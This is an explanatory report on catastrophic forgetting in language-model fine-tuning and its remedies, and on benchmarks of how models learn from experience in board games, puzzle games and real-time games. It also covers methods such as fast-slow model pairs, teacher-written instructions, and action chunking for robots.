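In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for a better explanation in a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. In the original model, they identified a circuit of 297 heads that together produced its answers. About 52% of those heads were still part of the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 68% in the model that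 also received reinforcement learning. They report that the second model retained its earlier skills better, despite its larger KL divergence.

This is weaker evidence against the KL explanation than it appears. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on prompts from the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. The model used the circuit to answer chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the circuit's survival provides little direct evidence about older skills. The reinforcement learning also started from the model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and a fairer comparison would have started both methods from the original model.

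Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear difference between the two methods in published models and reported the results together. Those models also differ in their data and developers, which could easily mask an effect. Matched experiments on small models therefore give good evidence that reinforcement learning has an advantage, but the size of that advantage in commercial training is unknown.

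Reinforcement learning is also limited as a way of adding knowledge, because it can only reward an answer that the model sometimes gives. A model that has never seen the name of a new prime minister is unlikely to guess it, so there is no correct answer to reinforce.

### Newer remedies and how far they have been tested

Several recent methods try to reduce the forgetting caused by supervised fine-tuning. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this forgetting to "confident conflicts", places in the training text where the model is almost certain of the next token but the text contains a different one. Training on these tokens changes the weights a lot. When the researchers left the worst conflicts out of the training, most of the forgetting disappeared.

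One fine-tuning method keeps every token but gives less weight to those on which the model is confident. It measures confidence by entropy, which is low when one continuation dominates and high when many are plausible. The experiments used three models, trained on 19,000 mathematics solutions. On the largest, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average mathematics score from 43.8 to 66.5 but lowered the general score from 84.8 to 81.6. With the new method, the scores were 65.5 and 83.7. The method prevented a smaller share of the loss on a 9-billion-parameter model, where the general score fell from 76.6 to 72.7, compared with 70.6 under ordinary fine-tuning.

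This approach suits training that adds a skill, but it could interfere with training that corrects outdated facts. If a model confidently names a former prime minister as the current one, the new name is a confident conflict, and the method would give it little weight in training.

Self-distillation tries to teach a model new information while keeping its answers close to what it would naturally write. The developer puts a worked example or a new document in the context window, then adjusts the weights so that the model makes similar predictions without that material. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this should reduce forgetting, particularly if the model generates fresh answers throughout training. Their experiments filtered the model's answers for correctness and gave it no new documents, so they support the principle but don't test this use of it.

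#### Scheduled replay

Replay works well when the old data is available. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a method for choosing the best times to do it. People remember more if they review material after gradually longer intervals, such as 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. *FOREVER* uses the same intervals but measures them by how far the model's weights have moved, with one "day" equal to the total movement during the first 24 training steps. At each review, the model trains on stored examples, with a penalty that holds its weights near their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when the weights are changing quickly.

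They kept 2% of the data from each task and trained a small set of added weights on three sequences of tasks. The table shows the average score of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model over all the tasks at the end of each sequence. Joint training, which mixes all the tasks from the start, gives the upper limit.

| Training method | 5 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 text-generation tasks |
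|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Joint training | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

FOREVER closed 80% to 85% of the gap between sequential and joint training. Replay at fixed intervals closed about 60% to 70%, so most of the benefit comes from keeping some old data at all. The best earlier method, which also used spaced reviews, came within about one point of FOREVER on each sequence. Feng and colleagues found similar improvements on models with up to 13 billion parameters. But their scores cover only the tasks in each sequence, so a model could score well while losing other abilities from its pretraining.

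#### Sparse memory and layered learning speeds

Another approach gives the model a large internal memory and changes only a small part of it at a time. The memory has many slots of trainable weights, and each input activates a few of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) chooses which slots to update with a rule borrowed from search engines. The rule favors slots that the new material activates often and other text activates rarely, so changing them should do little harm elsewhere. On factual questions, this method balanced learning and forgetting better than full fine-tuning or low-rank adaptation did.

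That method needs a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to existing models and tests choosing slots by KL divergence instead. The modified models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas full fine-tuning taught the models little and severely damaged their performance on school mathematics problems. Choosing slots by KL divergence preserved old abilities better when the new material gave only a weak training signal, but the best balance between learning and forgetting depended on the task. Both papers concentrate on facts, which a developer could also supply through a searchable database. It is less clear that a few slots could hold a skill that draws on many parts of the network, such as negotiating a contract.

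Nested Learning, which Google Research announced in November 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In Hope, a model built on this idea, some parts update often and absorb recent information, while others update rarely and preserve older knowledge. Hope extends the Titans memory module, and its design resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex. Google's published comparisons used models with around a billion parameters, so the design is promising but has not been shown to solve forgetting in commercial systems.

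Model merging takes less compute but has worked less well. It averages a model's weights from before and after training to try to combine the abilities of both versions. Harmon and colleagues tried it on three models with about 7 billion parameters. In two cases, adding even a little of the original model made the trained one worse. The third improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. The researchers merged only two versions at a time, while earlier successes often used eight or more.

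No one has publicly demonstrated any of these remedies on frontier models, those as large and capable as the best commercial ones. The largest model in the tests above had 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their KL result holds for frontier models. Larger models might forget less, since Harmon and colleagues generally saw forgetting decrease with size. Laboratories may use some of these methods privately.

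### Why developers still update models in batches

Developers mostly collect new material, train on it in one large round and release a new version. One reason is that training on mixed material works better than training on it in sequence. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, joint training beat sequential training by 30 to 42 points on the same tasks. A developer who waits for plenty of varied material can get closer to joint training than one who trains on each day's news as it arrives.

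Training in batches also takes less computation per lesson, because every update needs old material for replay as well as the new material, and reinforcement learning needs the model to generate many answers. With batches, a single set of weights can serve all customers. If each customer's copy learned separately, the company would have to store and maintain every copy. Small sets of added weights make the storage manageable, but the company would still have to check how each copy behaved.

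Testing is harder to speed up. Any change to the weights may invalidate earlier test results. If a full set of safety tests takes two weeks and the weights change every day, the version in use is always fourteen updates ahead of the last fully tested one. Quick automatic checks help, but the average score can stay level while the model starts failing questions it used to answer correctly. A developer who issues separate releases instead of updating the model continuously can test a fixed version thoroughly and return to the previous one if something goes wrong.

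Later training can also weaken safety behaviour that the model learned earlier, such as refusing dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting because fine-tuning so often erodes this behaviour. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found that this can happen even when the person fine-tuning the model has no harmful intent. If a model learned continuously from its users, every update would carry this risk.

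Chen and colleagues argue that a model's own outputs are safer to learn from than internet text or the experience of other agents. This could make more frequent updates practical, though developers would still need to test them. For now, developers have instead shortened the interval between batch updates, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Frequent releases keep a model's general knowledge fairly current, but they don't teach it about its recent mistakes in a particular workplace.

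## Tests of whether a deployed model learns from experience

A model with frozen weights can still get better at a job if its context window contains what it learned earlier. Two benchmarks test this kind of learning, and in 2026 they gave very different results. In one, models replay a long board game, and at first practice didn't help them. In the other, models play short puzzle games they have never seen, and the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months.

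### How a model with fixed weights adapts

A language model computes each new token from all the text in its context window, so its behavior depends on that text even though its weights stay fixed. If the window shows that a door opened when the player stepped on a blue tile, the model can look for a blue tile at the next door. This is called in-context learning, and its effect ends when the text leaves the window.

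A lesson lasts longer if the harness saves it as a note or a file, as with the stored note about a nut allergy. The model can also store a skill, which is a program or a set of instructions that it can reuse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra doing this in a harness that let it run code. In a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict how the guards moved. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

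Suppose an agent files a company's expense claims each month. In March, the finance system rejects a hotel receipt for €240 because claims above €200 need a manager's signature. The harness adds the rejection message to the model's context window, and the model gets the signature and resubmits the claim. It then writes a note that hotel receipts need a manager's signature, and the harness clears the window. In April, the harness loads the note, and the agent sends every hotel receipt to the manager, including one for €90. The agent doesn't repeat its March mistake, but it requests an unnecessary signature because its note left out the €200 limit.

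This cycle can lose information at other points too. The harness may show the model only part of a long error message. The model may draw the wrong lesson, for example that the system doesn't accept that hotel. If the window fills up before the end of the month, the harness usually compacts it by replacing older text with a summary, which may omit the limit. Some harnesses also discard the model's hidden reasoning after each request, so the model can see what it did but not why. By April the company may have changed its rule, leaving two contradictory notes.

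OpenAI has tried to reduce these losses with an experimental setting in Codex, its coding agent. The setting lets Astra search earlier messages and tool results for details that its notes leave out, but the model must first detect that something is missing.

### Replaying a board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wanted a game that models could not have memorised and that would reward practice. It chose Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced player two to four hours and offer 21 objectives.

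The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count, and the instructions encouraged them to take notes. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an expert human achieved. Newer models scored higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level.

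Much of the trouble came from fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which gave them 7.7. These figures fit the formula

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

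which is what you would expect if every round uses up one card in addition to the fatigue. A model that learned to play like the expert would therefore get almost twice as many rounds in which to pursue objectives. The models instead kept chasing objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were wearing them down.

The models also experimented too little. Players build their own deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, yet every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games.

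To find out whether the models were just bad at taking notes, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. With the guide, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they seemed to have trouble using good advice as well as writing it. A later guide with specific step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models struggled partly because they had trouble turning general advice into moves.

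The July result was preliminary. Each model had completed only one to three full runs, and the expert standard came from one person's memory of a recent game. The harness was also simple, although a few informal trials with more elaborate ones brought no significant improvement.

#### Later versions and scores

Epoch AI's current benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a better way to measure learning. In a long run, the model plays 10 games, and its result is the better of the last two. In a short run, it plays two games, is told that both count, and its result is the better of the two. The learning score is the long-run result minus the short-run result, so a model that reaches 9 objectives in short runs and 12 in long ones scores 3. Luck helps both results about equally because each is the better of two games.

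The first learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3. The earlier finding that models do not improve with practice therefore no longer holds, but the improvement is still modest for eight extra games. Runs of 18 playthroughs added so little that Epoch AI stopped doing them by default.

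Poor notes may explain why. Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, reviewed the first version and found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It recommended making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know whether models do this without being told. It accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most they could learn. A business using such agents could easily add that instruction.

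GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to an October update summarized on *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the benchmark's researchers. The card lets a player skip much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the game normally requires. The best player in a trial with 13 people had used it too, while earlier models had played it without discovering its full value. Epoch AI banned the card in September to keep the test from depending on a single trick.

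Astra did well to spot the trick, but its perfect score doesn't show whether it did so through practice or by reading the card database carefully before the first game. Only comparing long runs with short ones can show which. According to the benchmark's overview, frontier models now perform better on average than the median human participant. Comparing how fast people and models learn is harder. The human learning score is the difference between a person's first two games and their last two, and people may have tried less hard to score in the early games because they knew those games didn't count.

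### Learning an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a much shorter period. The player enters a turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal. They have to try actions, notice what changes, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Later levels require a deeper understanding of the same game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

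The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person. For each level it is

score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many as the person gets 25%. A model could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing others.

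Sources differ on the top score when the test came out in March 2026. The Decoder gave it as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while R&D World gives 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. At launch the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, but in September ARC Prize described it as the median of those who completed the level, which is easier to match. The easier baseline can't explain much of the later rise in scores. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

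#### Two scores for the same model

Astra's 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. ARC Prize also ran Astra with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. With this harness, Astra scored up to 99.9%. The table shows the results for each reasoning effort setting, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

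| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

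Astra's lowest score with the Provider Adapter is far above its best with the Standard harness, so keeping its earlier work mattered much more than extra reasoning effort. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time, probably because the model did not have to keep rediscovering what it had already worked out. GPT-5.6 Sol improved in a similar way, from 7.8% to 38.3%, when OpenAI kept its reasoning and compacted its context. The Decoder notes that OpenAI ran this test itself outside the official environment, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

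The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing developers, and the 99.9% is closer to what a customer gets from the model with its usual software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in treating the gap as a reason to discount the 99.9%. A harness can produce a misleading score if people build their own solutions into it. In tests with Duke University, which The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But the Provider Adapter supplies general memory management rather than strategies for particular games, so the reasoning it preserves is Astra's own.

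Astra's notes were also better than those in the early EBR-bench runs. It invented a compact notation for each game. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November. The list doesn't name the harness, but it gives GPT-6 as 99.95%, so these scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%. Some smaller models remain near zero. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test with static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at static puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can learn by trying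 things out.

#### Why the two tests differ

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one well-chosen experiment can establish a rule. In the board game Earthborne Rangers, a poor deck can do well once because the right cards came up. The model has to compare several long games to find out which deck is better, and the harness compacts the context several times during each one. The model therefore has to rely on notes it wrote many hours of play earlier. Most jobs are probably more like Earthborne Rangers in this respect. For example, a salesperson who loses a customer seldom learns exactly which sentence put the customer off.

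Training on similar games may also have raised the ARC-AGI-3 scores, since developers have known the format since March. If so, some of the models' apparent skill at learning new games is familiarity with this type of game. Epoch AI thought that focused training could plausibly raise scores on its own benchmark too. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as real progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it amounts to human-level general intelligence, because the games are closed-ended and far simpler than the real world.

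### Whether the weights need to change

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel first gives the case against his own view. During training, models need far more examples than people do, but the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Customers care about how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, so if a context window could hold six months of experience, the model might never need to change its weights.

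EBR-bench gives a rough idea of how much larger a context window would have to be to hold six months of full-time work. Models compact their context several times per playthrough, usually at 250,000 tokens, so one playthrough probably fills at least half a million. GPT-6.2 Astra's window of 1.05 million tokens would then hold about two playthroughs, or four to eight hours of human play. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so at the same rate the window would have to be 125 to 250 times as large. Some jobs produce less text than a card game, and good notes could greatly reduce the requirement because a full record of every working day is unnecessary.

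A longer window helps only if the model uses it well. In August, Epoch AI compared compacting at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the window was about 90% full. Waiting kept more of the original text in view but made two models play worse. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points lower, a difference of nearly three objectives, and Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points lower. Claude Fable 5 was the exception and scored 11.9 points higher. Patel quotes a possible explanation from Dario Amodei, that performance may degrade when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. More training on long contexts could fix that.

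Patel mainly objects that storing more and more text is the wrong kind of learning. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in its context window and uses them to generate the next one, so this store grows with the context. People instead compress their working experience into general understanding, and Patel thinks the compression itself helps them apply old lessons to new situations. He also considers the current arrangement wasteful. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes into serving customers, which reveals the mistakes a model makes in real offices, yet hardly any of this work improves the model.

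He adds that many skills are hard to teach before release. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming task, because each copy gets an identical version of the software, but nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company. To become good at such things, a model has to learn from a small amount of real experience, and Patel doubts that training on replayable tasks will teach it to do so. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against him, since Astra learned unfamiliar games from fewer actions than most people needed, but those games are easy to replay.

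Notes have practical advantages that Patel's argument leaves out. The company in the expenses example can read the note about hotel receipts, correct it, or delete it if the rule changes. A lesson stored in the weights is much harder to find or remove, and putting it there risks damaging other skills. The case for changing the weights is strongest for lessons that people can't easily write down, such as an experienced salesperson's sense that a customer is about to leave.

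Either kind of learning would complicate safety testing. Epoch AI points out that a system able to learn unfamiliar tasks could gain dangerous capabilities after its release, when the developer has finished testing it. This could happen even with frozen weights. An agent whose notes folder contains working attack programs is more dangerous than an agent with identical weights and an empty folder.

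In 2025, Amodei based his optimism about continual learning on "some evidence", Transformer reports, but he named no method or date. His colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfactory solution in 2026. By early December, leading models such as GPT-6.2 Astra still reached customers with frozen weights, so the problem had not been solved if a solution means a model whose weights keep improving through use.

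If better use of context and notes is enough, Douglas has a stronger case. Frontier models now master unfamiliar puzzle games, and they improve somewhat with practice at a long board game, which they did not do in July. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Weak learning may be only one reason, because a model can also fail a task on the first day for lack of skill or care.

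## Tests in which the environment does not wait

Earthborne Rangers and the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, so a model can spend a minute on a move with no penalty except the added expense. Several newer benchmarks keep the game running while the model works out what to do, and frontier models do badly on them. In one of these tests, GPT-6 Astra, which scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, passed only 9% of the small real-time games, compared with 75% when the same games paused for each answer.

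### Why reasoning takes time

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time and runs its network again for each token. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) timed DeepSeek's models and found that each extra token added about 0.047 seconds. At that rate, 8,000 tokens of reasoning take more than six minutes.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish response latency from action age, which they define as

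action age = time the action takes effect − time of the observation

The two differ when a finished answer has to wait until the game next accepts a move. Action age matters more for the result, because an action's effect depends on the state of the game when it takes effect.

In their example from Snake, a safe move became fatal because the model answered too late. The player steers a snake towards food while avoiding obstacles and decoys, and the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds (ms). At step 201, the model chose to turn left, which was safe, but its answer took 824 ms. By then the snake had moved another square down. The turn took effect on the following step, where the square to the left held a deadly decoy. An answer about 160 ms faster would have avoided it. If the model observed the board at step 201, the response latency was 824 ms and the action age was 1,334 ms, or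 two steps.

### RealtimeBench

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench, published in October 2026, to measure how much such delays hurt performance. It has 180 tasks, 30 for each of six game types. The games are Snake, Tetris, Mario (a platform game), Temple (running and dodging obstacles), River (flying and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). Ten tasks of each type are for testing, and the other 20 are for developing and checking improvements.

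The harness describes the state of the game in text and offers the model a choice of legal actions. Until the answer arrives, the previous action stays in force, so Mario keeps running towards the enemy. The score for each game is

score = 100 × (furthest progress / reference target)

with a maximum of 100. The target in Snake is 85 pieces of food, so a snake that eats 17 before it dies scores 20.

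The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a decision model that takes about half a second. Jev gives each available option a probability instead of writing text. The table shows their average scores on the test tasks.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
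| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 1.51 | 28.31 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol is better at five of the six games when they pause for its response, but worse at all six when they keep running. In Snake, its median response took 14 seconds, long enough for the snake to make 21 moves. It scored 0.12 in Snake without pauses, equivalent to one piece of food in ten games.

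Jev also loses more than half its average score under the live clock, so half a second is still too slow for most of these games. When the researchers sped the games up, Jev's average fell further, to about 10.9 at 1.5 times normal speed and 6.6 at double speed. Bird is the exception, probably because the model chooses a whole schedule of flaps, which continues while the model prepares its next answer.

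Speed alone isn't enough either. The fastest model, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds per response and scored 7.42. The highest average score was 16.62, from StartLux 27B, which took 0.82 seconds. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that quick, sensible choices may do little to help a model complete a longer task. Three models, including Jev, each chose correctly in 67.8% of single steps taken from recorded tasks, but they completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of whole tasks. One likely reason is that a wrong move in a running task changes every situation that follows.

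### The same games at different speeds

RealtimeBench tested GPT-6.1-sol only at medium reasoning effort, so it doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded at a lower setting. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) provides evidence from GPT-6 Astra that it would not have. This benchmark has 100 small games that a model plays from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In one, the model must enter a code by clicking keys that drift around the screen.

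Astra passed 8% of these games at low reasoning effort and 9% at extra-high effort. The extra reasoning improved its decisions but also delayed them. With the games paused, the same change in effort raised the pass rate from 58% to 75%.

Aggarwal and Welleck also slowed the games down without changing anything else. At extra-high effort, Astra's pass rate was 17% at a quarter of normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. This is strong evidence that Astra's slowness causes most of its failures. But even at a sixty-fourth of normal speed, Astra remained 18 points below its paused score, so part of the difficulty may be dealing with a scene that changes at all.

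One of the benchmark's authors played 20 of the games without having seen them before and passed nine (45%), averaging 2.2 minutes per game. Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt. One person playing 20 games gives only a rough human standard, but the gap is large.

Ordinary improvements in model speed look too small to solve this problem. Astra still failed 83% of the games when they were slowed by a factor of four, which helps it more than a fast mode like Claude Fable 5.2's would. *StreamingThinker* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to start reasoning before they had received the whole question. This cut the wait for an answer by more than 60% on written problems that arrived at speaking pace. The paper didn't test the method in a moving environment, where information never stops arriving.

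### A fast model and a slow model together

Wen and colleagues proposed AgileThinker, which runs two models at once. A slow model plans without interruption. Shortly before each move is due, a fast model looks at the latest state of the game, reads what the slow model has written so far and chooses the move. In one game of Snake, the slow model was still working from an old position, but its output already included a warning that eating the nearest food would trap the snake. The fast model used this warning to steer towards safer food.

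The Real-Time Reasoning Gym tests agents in three games: Snake; Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road; and Overcooked, a cooking game with a scripted partner. It measures time in tokens so that the results do not depend on hardware. The game moves forward whenever the agent has generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action.

The pair kept much of the planner's ability to plan ahead and much of the fast model's ability to act in time. When the researchers cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the pair fell from 0.90 to 0.58. When they made the games harder, the fast model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while the pair fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

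In a further test using a real clock, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, compared with 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57 for the fast model alone. However, these games advanced only once every six minutes. The snake in RealtimeBench moves about 540 times as often, and at 0.047 seconds per token a model could write only 14 tokens between the snake's moves. The results are therefore good evidence for dividing the work between two models, but they do not show whether the fast model could keep up with an ordinary video game.

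The method also requires access to the slow model's reasoning as the model generates it. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't give customers that access, although those companies could build such a system themselves.

### Instructions written between games

Pan and colleagues keep the slow model out of live play. In their method, Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI), GPT-6.1-sol teaches Jev. Jev first plays the practice tasks under the live clock. The teacher studies the recordings and tries different moves from saved moments in paused or slowed copies of the game. It then drafts instructions, Jev tests them at full speed, and the teacher revises them. Jev adopts the revised instructions only if they raise its score on a separate set of validation tasks.

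The instructions are short and practical. In Mario, Jev should release the jump button before trying to jump again. In Snake, it should keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev's weights never change, so this is another form of learning through notes.

Two rounds of teaching raised Jev's average on the test tasks from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games, and cost about $24 in total. The new average is well above that of the best untaught model, but below the 28.31 that Jev scored without teaching when the games paused. Practice by both the teacher and the student seems to matter. After one round, the full method scored 19.35, compared with 14.14 when only the teacher practised and 13.07 when only the student did, which is no better than no teaching. The researchers didn't give every version the same amount of practice, so these differences are only approximate.

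The same instructions helped some other models. StartLux 4B's average score rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four fifths of this gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.04 to 64.51. The larger StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple.

TORSI's teacher practised on the same types of game that the test used. TORSI also depends on replaying the same moment many times, and a robot that has dropped a glass can't go back to the moment before. Dwarkesh Patel's doubt about skills that nobody can rehearse applies here too, unless a simulation is close enough to the real environment.

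### Training under a running clock

Reinforcement learning normally takes place in environments that wait, so models have no reason to learn when to stop thinking. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, published in late November, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in games that didn't wait. They made three changes to ordinary training:

- The game moves forward after a fixed number of tokens, even if the model is still reasoning.
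- Each new state of the game enters the context window immediately, so the model can change its mind halfway through a line of reasoning.
- Training starts at a gentle 1,600 tokens per step and speeds up gradually. To reach 50 tokens per step, the interval shrinks by about a fifth every 40 training steps.

The table shows how much of the available reward the model earned in Snake on the kinds of task it had trained on. Each row adds one change to the row above.

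| Training method | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Running clock | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On a Snake task that the model hadn't trained on, the full method scored 0.89 at the slowest of these speeds and 0.60 at the fastest. The gradual speed-up added only 0.03 at the fastest speed, so some of its benefit didn't transfer to the new task.

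The models failed in different ways in Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a road. On an unfamiliar version with 50 tokens per step, the model with ordinary training lost every game because a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. Another model, which had learned to work within a strict limit on its reasoning, always moved in time but lost 75.8% of its games through bad moves. The model trained with all three changes won 69.3%. It had learned to move quickly when waiting was dangerous and to think longer when it was safe.

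The same comparison included a version of AgileThinker, which did poorly. It used the small Qwen model in place of DeepSeek's much larger ones, so the result doesn't show which approach is better for a strong model. Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in simple two-dimensional games and measured time in tokens. Their gradual speed-up also requires control over the clock, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road.

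### Programs that act for the model

When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to run code, it wrote programs that took screenshots, found the relevant objects and clicked on them without waiting for Astra's next response. In the game with the drifting keys, its program located each key by matching images and clicked within 200 ms. Astra's pass rate rose from 9% to 31%, but only from 66% to 74% on versions of the games that didn't require quick reactions.

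This remedy seems to depend on the model's skill. The weaker GPT-6 Luna improved only from 1% to 5%. In 2025, Wen and colleagues found that programs written by DeepSeek's R1 helped in Freeway but did worse in Snake and Overcooked than moves R1 chose directly. Programs also work badly when the model can't foresee what they will need to recognise. Still, a slow model can build a fast system, so you can't judge from the model's response time how quickly an agent can act once it has had time to prepare.

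### How robots move while they compute

A robot's surroundings keep changing while its model computes, and its joints need instructions more often than a large model can provide them. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a typical model that turns camera images and a spoken or written command into movements takes 50 to 300 ms per prediction. The motors in the joints need a new target at least once every 20 ms.

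The usual solution is for the model to predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, all at once. The robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. Suppose each chunk contains 50 targets, enough for one second. The robot takes a new picture every half second, and the model needs 200 ms to turn it into a new chunk. By the time that chunk arrives, the robot has carried out ten more targets from the old one, so it starts the new chunk at the eleventh target.

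The new chunk may not continue smoothly from the movement in progress. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduced a way to join the two. The software estimates the next delay from earlier ones and leaves unchanged the movements that the robot will make during that time. The model then generates the rest of the chunk to continue from those movements.

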